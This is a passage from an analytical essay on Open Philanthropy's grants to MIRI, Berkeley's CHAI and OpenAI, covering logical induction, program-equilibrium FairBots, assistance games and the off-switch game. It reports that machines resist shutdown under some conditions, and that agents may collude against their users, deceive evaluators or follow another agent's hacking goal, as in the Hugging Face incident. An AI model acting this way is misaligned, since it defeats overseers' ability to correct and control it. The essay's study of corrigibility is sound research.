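The review had two weaknesses. MIRI considered logical induction its best result, but only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, because MIRI had not yet written it up. All four advisers had also just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a rival approach. This probably did not matter much, because the outside reviewers were unimpressed too, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the adviser most favourable to MIRI.

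Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000 for one year. It made the grant because it thought that its own judgment might be wrong and that the field needed some people who expected the worst. It also wanted to pay MIRI's staff for the time they had put into the review. It chose the amount partly to show that it saw real value in MIRI without endorsing its plans for growth.

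### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant so far, called the reviews "generally negative" and said the criticisms were mostly reasonable. It added that two of the papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explained how the two papers were connected. One showed how to respect logical relationships, so that two statements that cannot both be true get probabilities adding up to no more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns, such as the digits of π. The simple methods for doing these conflicted, and MIRI found its better result while trying to combine them. Soares conceded that neither paper was compelling by itself, which made it odd to submit them to reviewers who had to judge each on its merits.

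Soares also answered the complaint that real AI systems do not reason by proving theorems. He didn't expect them to, but any real system will have too little time to work out everything that follows from what it knows, and logic offered the simplest setting for studying that problem. He traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He thought that aligning a very capable AI would be much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first.

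### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out a way to be sensibly unsure about mathematical facts that nobody has yet worked out. Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for such doubt. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although nobody has checked. Because this is a mathematical truth, it follows from "1 + 1 = 2", and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

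Their method treats beliefs as market prices. An imaginary share in each mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 75% chance of being true. The reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as mathematicians publishing checked proofs, adds to a list of known theorems every day.

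Traders try to profit from the reasoner's mistakes. Each trader follows a strategy that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day, based on prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Each way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems known by a given day gives the trader's holdings a value on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

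For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. To avoid this, the reasoner has to raise its price toward $1. It must learn less obvious patterns for the same reason, often well before anyone finds a proof. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents, because otherwise a trader could get rich by steadily buying or selling such shares.

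The definition requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that even the sentence "This sentence's price is below 50 cents" can have a stable price. At any price below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share is too cheap, and at 50 cents or more it is false and the share is too expensive. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. If its orders change continuously, there must be a price between one at which it buys and one at which it sells where it does neither.

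The same fact makes it possible to build a logical inductor. A program goes through the list of efficient traders, adds more of them each day to one large trader, and looks for prices at which that trader has no trade worth making. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be.

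### One good review and $14 million

In 2017 a machine learning researcher sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but said the field generally regarded this person as outstanding. It said it had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work. It was still sceptical on balance, but now saw a much stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups.

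| Year | Grant to MIRI | Period | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | The review, with strong reservations |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | The favourable opinion of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Not explained in detail |

The committee's grant added to the 2017 award. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that its view of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses had barely changed. The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. Together with the remaining 2019 money, it covered about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years, according to MIRI (2020).

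This is a fairly pure example of hits-based giving. In 2017 Dewey estimated only about a 10% chance that this kind of research, even once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI. Even for such a bet, one enthusiastic expert is weak evidence, since a funder that consults enough experts will eventually find one who likes almost anything. The grants then grew to several times their original size without any published review as thorough as the one in 2016.

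Open Philanthropy also cannot take credit for logical induction, because earlier donors had paid for the work and MIRI had the result before the first $500,000 arrived. Without Open Philanthropy, MIRI would probably have continued on about $2 million a year, so the grants mainly paid for its growth after 2016.

### What researchers have done with the mathematics

Agent foundations has kept a small following among theorists. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, presents logical induction alongside an idea about how programs might cooperate, which Yudkowsky, Christiano, Fallenstein and others developed.

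That idea starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The system can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both FairBots will find it and cooperate. It can therefore prove that they cooperate, so they do.

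FairBot either finds a proof or fails to. Levine suggests logical induction for an agent that needs some degree of confidence about an unfamiliar program before it has a proof. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, ask how such limited reasoners should make decisions, including in games against each other. Abram Demski was at MIRI at the time. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, had worked out for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) takes up another device from this research, an imaginary oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

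This work is all still theoretical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credits logical induction with avoiding mistakes in earlier models of limited reasoners, but says it sets no upper limit on what a reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of the computing power a task will need. Levine lists as an open problem how long a proof two FairBots would have to search for in practice. Even a practical version might not make people safer. Levine warns that AI agents that can read each other's code could also collude against the people they work for.

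### The research push that "largely failed"

In 2017, MIRI began looking for a new way to build AI that people could align, one that did not depend on the training methods behind deep learning. It kept most of this work secret because it feared the results might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Agent foundations was not MIRI's largest project from 2017 on.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* announced that the project had, in Soares's words, "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether it had failed because they carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was wrong. He thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AI might match people at most intellectual work. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project or moved to something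 else.

MIRI's leaders deserve credit for saying this openly rather than waiting for an outside evaluator to do so. But the secrecy made the failure worse, because outsiders learned little from it, while a published failure at least lets other researchers see what did not work. MIRI's spending had peaked that year at $7.7 million, and Open Philanthropy was due to pay about $4.4 million more for 2021.

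Some of the money produced useful research. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be wrong. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for making advanced machine learning systems safe, and this work was more directly relevant to the AI that companies were building.

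### Were the advisers right about deep learning?

Only half of the advisers' 20-year period has passed, but their condition is close to being met. Deep learning systems now carry out complex projects and help make mathematical discoveries. In July 2026, according to Levine, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal.

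On the evidence to date, the advisers were right, since agent foundations has done little to make such systems safe. Developers rely on human feedback and, as Levine notes, on monitoring the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Neither method came from MIRI's mathematics.

Soares's 2016 belief about changing which kind of AI came first has held up poorly. The 2017 project tried to do this, but deep learning still came first. His other belief, that alignment will be much harder without a principled understanding of AI's reasoning, may still prove correct. If so, the advisers underestimated how much the world needed this understanding but were still right that it would not arrive in time. MIRI's leaders more or less agreed with them about the timing when they gave up partly because progress was too slow.

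The advisers could still be wrong. AI agents have begun to deal with each other, the situation that the work on FairBot describes, and AI systems good at proofs might finish in months what MIRI could not finish in years. That would be a reason to continue some of this research, but it would do little to justify the 2017 project, because MIRI never published most of it.

### From research to public warning

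In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main work. Its leaders thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. In a Time magazine article that March, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs. One MIRI researcher disagreed with the change, arguing that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical appeals to the public.

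By 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky. A second team studied how governments could monitor AI chips and wrote a draft international agreement to halt the AI race. MIRI still paid for a small amount of alignment research.

Open Philanthropy's money probably helped make this possible. MIRI (2025) said it had not needed to run a fundraiser for six years because of support it received in 2020 and 2021. Most of Open Philanthropy's funding was general support, so MIRI could abandon the plan that had attracted it without having to return the money.

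### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Soares and Yudkowsky's book, published on 16 September 2025, argues that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. It ranked seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The ranks show that the book sold well for a short time, but not how many copies it sold, and one commenter on the post noted that it had few Amazon reviews. MIRI says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it has earned.

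Reviewers were divided on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The New Yorker and the Guardian put it among their best books of 2025, according to the bookshop Tattered Cover's listing, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The economist Ben Bernanke, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several former White House security officials endorsed it. Clara Collier, reviewing it for Asterisk magazine, found it less coherent than the pair's earlier writing. She objected that Yudkowsky's conclusions had stayed the same since 2008, even though modern AI works quite differently from anything he imagined then. For instance, today's systems learn from human writing, which might give them something like human values.

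A year later, politicians were proposing much of what the book had asked for. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a plan to ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The plan would also pause advanced AI until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid.

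The book probably made a real but modest contribution to this, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. MIRI says that several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but this is secondhand evidence from an interested party. Rapid progress in AI and the Hugging Face incident were also strong causes. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators in September, and the announced speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated that incident (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). None of them works for MIRI.

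Whether this influence is good depends on whether MIRI is right about the danger. If superintelligence built by current methods would kill everyone, almost any delay would be worthwhile. If the danger is small or manageable, a permanent ban would give up enormous benefits in medicine and science for very little in return.

### Moskovitz's gift and the argument over the record

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million toward a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any single grant MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy, which he had largely financed. It also supported rather different work, since MIRI now spends its money mostly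 on public warning and policy, and much less on mathematics.

During the fundraiser, critics asked MIRI for a list of its projects with their costs and results. An employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI tries many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who want a specific product should give elsewhere. The employee described agent foundations as "a slam dunk at the time" and said the book felt like one too. The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had ended in essentially nothing but had still been the right bet.

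The defence is strongest on the last point, because a failed project can still have been a reasonable gamble. But MIRI has not published enough for anyone else to check whether this one was. The employee also said that MIRI's private estimates of its chances had proved fairly accurate, which would be good evidence if MIRI released them. Grantees still need to track their results under hits-based giving, because a donor who backs ten long shots needs to know which ones succeeded.

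The claim for agent foundations is too strong. Theorists still build on its ideas, but they have not yet made any widely used AI system safer. The case for the book is better than the critics allow, because few organisations of MIRI's size have put their main demand in front of so many politicians. On deep learning, the employee argued that MIRI's case never depended on how people build AI, only on how powerful it becomes and how precisely they can set its goals. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks one wrong guess about technology defeats the whole argument, but a weaker one to Collier, because how precisely people can set an AI's goals surely depends on how they build it.

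## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, from 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell, a co-author of the most widely used university textbook on AI, a five-year grant of $5,555,550. The grant launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, with smaller groups at Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy published no reservations about it, though it had strong reservations about the $500,000 it gave MIRI the same year.

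### The case for a centre

Open Philanthropy argued for the grant mainly as a way to build the field of AI safety, though it also listed some topics the centre might study, such as how a machine could learn people's values from text and video. It expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers on it, and a well-funded group at a major university to help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. Its impression from looking at how earlier donors built new fields was that the successful ones very often funded academic centres, but it did not say how often the unsuccessful ones had done so too.

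Russell was a large part of the attraction. Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about, and it thought he explained them well.

As an experiment, Open Philanthropy also wrote down a forecast. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

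The funder was evidently satisfied. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records another $200,000 in November 2019 for research by students and postdocs. The January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years more than doubled the annual support. Open Philanthropy's one-sentence justification was that the money would let CHAI expand its research and student training.

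### Machines that do not know what people want

In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, blamed this approach for social media feeds that aim only to keep users engaged and, in his view, push them toward extremes. The designers left something people care about out of the objective, and the machine could not detect the omission.

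CHAI's alternative is the assistance game, in which the machine does well only if the outcome suits the person. The machine starts with a range of guesses about what the person wants and revises them as it watches what the person does. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear a table that has a half-finished jigsaw on it. A robot whose fixed objective is an empty table would sweep the jigsaw into a box. A robot in an assistance game would do badly if it did that and its owner wanted to keep the jigsaw intact, so it has a reason to ask first.

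The idea is older than the centre. Russell, his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two Berkeley colleagues, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, published it in June 2016, two months before the grant. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper about when people should supervise AI agents, also credits Fern and colleagues with introducing such games independently in 2014. Open Philanthropy therefore paid to develop an idea that would have existed without its grant.

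### The off-switch game

The centre's best-known result concerns whether a machine will let people turn it off. As Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*, a machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, shows that making the machine uncertain about its objective can remove this reason.

The machine moves first. It can act at once, which prevents the person from stopping it, or switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which chance determines the action's value and only the person knows that value. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10, and that the person always decides correctly.

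| Machine's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is the machine's best choice because the person will stop the action exactly when stopping it serves the machine's objective. The machine therefore leaves its off switch alone, even without a rule against disabling it.

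Real people make mistakes. If the person errs at a rate *e*, they allow a good action 1 − *e* of the time, which adds 6 × (1 − *e*) to the value of waiting. They allow a bad action *e* of the time, which subtracts 4 × *e*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 0.4. At higher error rates, the machine does better by ignoring the person.

The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the machine gives the action a probability *p* of being good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only when *p* is less than 1 − *e*, which means the machine's confidence is lower than the rate at which the person is right. If the person is right 95% of the time, a machine that is 99% sure will not wait, because acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.4.

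This calculation doesn't require the machine's confidence to be justified. Russell conceded in 2020 that a machine built on wrong assumptions could come to believe, mistakenly, that it knew exactly what people wanted, and would then resist shutdown. He claimed only to have "taken a bite out of" the problem. Some of the centre's supporters were less careful. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, which recommends the centre to donors, credits the centre with a proof that assistance games lead to AI systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans".

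CHAI's researchers also studied how obedient a machine should be, and found that it performs best when it neither always obeys nor always acts on its own judgment. Russell concluded from this that companies that want efficient products will tend to build systems that sometimes ignore their users.

Another extension treats the designers' instructions as evidence of what they want. Suppose designers score a delivery robot on how it drives along dry roads and never think about ice. An ordinary robot would apply the same scoring to an icy road. CHAI's version assumes the scoring is reliable only for the conditions the designers had in mind. It is therefore unsure how much harm driving on ice would do, so it goes around the ice.

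### Objections and replies

Later work has mostly confirmed that the off-switch result depends on its conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine will never disable the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is not fully rational, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want, and even then it may not. The paper advises against building AI on models that do not account for their own uncertainty.

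A more serious problem is that a capable AI will often know things that people do not. *The Oversight Game* describes a 2025 result by Andrew Garber and colleagues, who showed that such private information can lead even a machine that shares a person's goals to resist shutdown. For example, a machine may have checked a suspicious-looking file and found it harmless. If its owner does not know this and would switch the machine off, it may serve the owner better by not giving them the chance to do so. The gap in knowledge will presumably widen as AI improves, so the argument could be weakest for the most capable systems, where people need it most. CHAI at least helped to find this flaw, since Garber worked on the subject there as an intern.

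*The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human override hinders an AI whatever its goal, points to a condition that the original paper had acknowledged. If the machine can learn what people want in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out what they want, and then decide. The 2026 paper still treats an AI that is unsure of its goal as an important exception to its argument. It also accepts that rewarding deference in training could make AI systems accept correction, provided the habit carries over to situations unlike those in training.

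*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the whole framework. In assistance games, the machine has to discover which utility function a person has, on the assumption that they have a consistent one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values have no common measure. Someone torn between a job abroad and a sick parent may have no rate at which they would trade one for the other, so if a machine kept asking, their answers might depend on how it phrased the question.

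This objection probably damages the larger theory more than the off-switch game, which needs only a person who can usually tell whether a particular action is better than doing nothing. Russell raised a related concern from within CHAI in 2020, writing that the first version of the theory assumed that people's preferences stay the same, which could produce machines that freely change what people want. The centre has studied people who are irrational, who disagree with each other or who are unsure of their own preferences, but he still listed most of the hard questions as open.

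*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a different way to build machines that accept shutdown and correction. It gives the machine a small set of separate goals rather than relying on doubt about what people want. *The Oversight Game* explains that the machine ranks these goals in strict order. The 2025 paper tests its proposal on a version of the off-switch game, so CHAI's work was useful even to researchers who rejected its solution.

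### What AI companies used instead

AI companies have not adopted assistance games as their main training method. They rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, set out in 2017. Academics elsewhere were working on similar methods, including Khanh Nguyen, who had trained text-writing systems on human ratings before he came to CHAI as a fellow.

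The two approaches share an origin. In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng described how a machine could work out someone's goals from their behavior, and learning goals from people's choices between two answers is closely related. Russell can therefore claim some part in the method's history, but he did this work sixteen years before Open Philanthropy's grant.

Human feedback also leaves out the part of the theory that CHAI considered most important, the system's uncertainty about its objective. In the usual version, a company trains one model to predict which answers people will prefer and then trains the main system to score well on those predictions. The score is a fixed target for the main system, which makes the method much closer to Russell's standard model than to the replacement he proposed. CHAI has shown that many rival methods fit within its framework, but only after other people had invented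 them.

Russell predicted the difficulty in 2020, when he wrote that most AI researchers were unlikely to abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice. That evidence was slow to arrive. *The Oversight Game* calls AssistanceZero, published in 2025, the first method for solving assistance games that can handle large problems. Cassidy Laidlaw, a doctoral student at CHAI, and colleagues tested it in the building game Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> goals and the AI had to help without knowing which. This was an advance, but by then companies had spent years building their products around human feedback.

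The centre has probably had more influence as a critic. Scott Emmons, another of Russell's students, helped show that human feedback can teach an AI to deceive when the AI sees more than the person judging it. CHAI's members and collaborators also found a simple strategy that beat Go programs capable of defeating any human player, though no person would have fallen for it (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*). This is good evidence that a system can do extremely well in ordinary tests and still have serious weaknesses.

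### Where the people went

By 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate students and postdocs. Its *Our People* page lists 22 alumni, of whom 15 were doctoral students and the rest were mostly postdocs, research fellows and engineers. The centre gives their posts as follows.

| Employer | Alumni | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |
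| Technology companies | 8 | Rohin Shah and Alex Turner (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| AI safety nonprofits | 5 | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Adam Gleave (FAR AI), Lawrence Chan (METR, which tests what AI systems can do) |
| Other, or no post given | 2 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

Some of these entries are old, so a few people may have moved by late 2026. Hadfield-Menell's still lists his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming. The list also omits Emmons, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Rosie Campbell, a former assistant director who became managing director of Eleos AI Research. Both appear among the affiliates instead.

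This is an impressive record for a centre whose main funder initially gave it about $1 million a year. Five of the 22 are assistant professors and can train their own students. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university with a talk about the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals. If so, his hiring was close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for in 2016.

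CHAI was only partly responsible for these careers. Five of the 15 doctoral students had started at Berkeley by 2015, before the centre existed, and several had other supervisors. Hendrycks wrote his best-known papers with Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, whom CHAI lists only as affiliates. Shah is a better example of the centre's influence. After three years studying programming languages, he became convinced that AI safety was important, and he joined CHAI in 2017. He then started the Alignment Newsletter, which had summarised almost 1,500 technical papers by 2020 and had more than 1,700 subscribers.

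About 60 people have also finished internships at CHAI. Beth Barnes, who was in the first group in 2017, later founded METR, and Neel Nanda went on to lead research at Google DeepMind on the inner workings of neural networks. At least four interns returned to CHAI as doctoral students. Internships last only a few months, and CHAI chose applicants who were already interested in AI safety, so it probably deserves a small share of the credit for each intern's later work.

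The centre's own figures are somewhat generous. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) counted 54 papers and six new PhDs in the 18 months to the end of 2021, but one of the six, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc. The papers include plenty of work on making machines learn faster or explore better, which is capabilities research. They also include Hendrycks's test of general knowledge for language models. Companies soon used the test to show off each new model, so it may have sped up the race between them as well as helping people measure progress.

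Whether the people who went to AI companies have done good depends on what they work on there. Shah, Turner and Toyer joined safety teams, while others took more general research jobs. Dragan, one of the centre's founding faculty, joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its work on safety and alignment. That gave her more influence over a leading company than any of CHAI's papers had. The centre still lists most of its founding faculty, although Joseph Halpern of Cornell has died. Two more recent additions, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, work mainly on health and social questions.

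### Russell in public

Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, presented the argument for assistance games to general readers. The Financial Times, the Guardian, the Daily Telegraph and Forbes named it among their best books. Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said it had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. Publishers ask for comments like this, but eminent scientists rarely say in print that a book changed their minds. Open Philanthropy's direct contribution was a small one, a $17,000 payment to a publicity firm to promote the book.

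Russell's textbook may matter more in the long run. Almost 1,500 universities use it, and the fourth edition, published in 2020, covers the risks of fixed objectives and most of CHAI's technical work on assistance games. Students who have never heard of AI safety will read about it in an ordinary course. Russell would have revised the book without the grant, but the centre's research gave him more material for it.

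Russell reached his largest audiences through broadcasting and film. His 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC had an audience in the tens of millions, according to the centre. *Slaughterbots*, his 2017 short film about small armed drones, had more than 75 million views by Tallinn's count. The film did little to explain the alignment problem, because its weapons work as their owners intend. Russell argues, though, that failing to restrict such weapons would make it harder to restrict other dangerous AI.

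Russell's effect on governments is harder to establish, because his long record of meetings shows that officials wanted his advice but not that they took it. In the first half of 2023 he met officials at Downing Street, the staff of several US senators and people working on the European Union's AI Act. In May 2023, while the Act was still a draft, he described his own part as "instrumental" in getting it to treat the systems that recommend posts and videos as high-risk. The final version left those systems off its high-risk list.

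Russell also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It tries to bring together researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about losing control of advanced AI, two groups that have often been hostile to each other. That is a sensible aim for someone with Russell's standing, but it is too early to judge the association.

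### Berkeley without the grant

Even without the grant, Russell would have kept working on the subject. In 2016 he already had his FLI award, about $280,000 from the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years for the Berkeley branch of the Leverhulme centre. He had taught a course on human-compatible AI that spring. Abbeel and Dragan were already on the faculty, and Hadfield-Menell was their student.

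Without the grant, Russell would not have had the centre. Open Philanthropy understood that most of his other funding was already committed and that he did not plan to announce a new centre without substantial new money. It knew of no other donor who would provide this soon. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for these grants was fierce. He probably did not get one, since CHAI still described itself as relying on private gifts in 2023.

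The grant probably gave the centre a larger group several years earlier than it would otherwise have had, with fellowships, interns and an annual workshop that grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020. A little over half of the 2020 attendees said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work, though people who attend such a workshop are probably already considering a change. Some of the staff already worked in AI safety, so hiring them did not add people to the field. Andrew Critch, for example, took leave from MIRI to help launch the centre and became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

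Good students were also starting to apply to Berkeley because of the centre. The university's AI admissions committee, which included several CHAI faculty, noticed a growing number of applicants mentioning it, and a record six new doctoral students joined in autumn 2020. Many would have studied AI anyway, but fewer would have found a supervisor who wanted them to work on its dangers. That opportunity was scarce in 2017 and much more common by 2023, so the first grant looks like better value than the renewal.

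CHAI has remained dependent on one funder, Open Philanthropy. In June 2022, the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put CHAI's funding from Open Philanthropy at just over $17.1 million, compared with about $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's three direct grants now total $17.7 million, so its April 2024 change to the size of the renewal probably added around $600,000.

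The renewal was due to run out around January 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. The university pays its professors regardless, and some students bring their own fellowships, including one who started in autumn 2025 with money from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The interns, postdocs and workshops have neither source of funding. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022. This was a modest start for a centre that was supposed to make AI safety an ordinary academic subject, because such subjects can usually get public money.

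## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, seven months after launching Russell's centre, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. OpenAI was then a fifteen-month-old nonprofit laboratory that hoped to build AGI for everyone's benefit. It has since become mainly a business, worth $852 billion according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

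People in AI safety have argued about this grant more than any other. Some think it is probably the best grant Open Philanthropy ever made, while others think everyone who recommended it should lose their influence over the field.

### What Open Philanthropy was buying

Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that part of the purpose of the $30 million grant was to get a board seat for a few years, so that Open Philanthropy could help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development". *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) quotes Open Philanthropy's statement that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also expected general support for OpenAI to do some good by itself. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible, but by 2017 it no longer saw any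 clear disagreement.

Open Philanthropy disclosed close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as its head, Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he married that August and who joined OpenAI in 2018. He also took the board seat himself. These ties gave him unusually good information about OpenAI, but they also made it harder for him, or for anyone who worked for him, to conclude that OpenAI was a danger.

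Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years. In the thorough review, it planned to assess whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risk and whether its own involvement was helping. It does not seem to have published that review or made a second grant to OpenAI, since people who looked found neither. The lack of a second grant is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's opinion, because by 2020 OpenAI had a rich investor and no longer needed donations. The lack of a published review is more disappointing, because Open Philanthropy had published a detailed assessment of MIRI when it gave MIRI one-sixtieth as much.

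### The grant beside OpenAI's other money

OpenAI's founders and backers announced $1 billion in commitments in 2015, but according to TechStory, tax filings show that donors gave the nonprofit only $133.2 million from its founding through 2021.

| Source | Amount | Compared with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, from 2017 | $30 million | |
| Elon Musk, in the first years | $38 million | 1.3 times as much |
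| All donations to the nonprofit through 2021 | $133.2 million | 4.4 times as much |
| Microsoft's first investment, 2019 | $1 billion | 33 times as much |

Open Philanthropy therefore supplied a little under a quarter of all donations to OpenAI. Its grant came two years before Microsoft's much larger investment.

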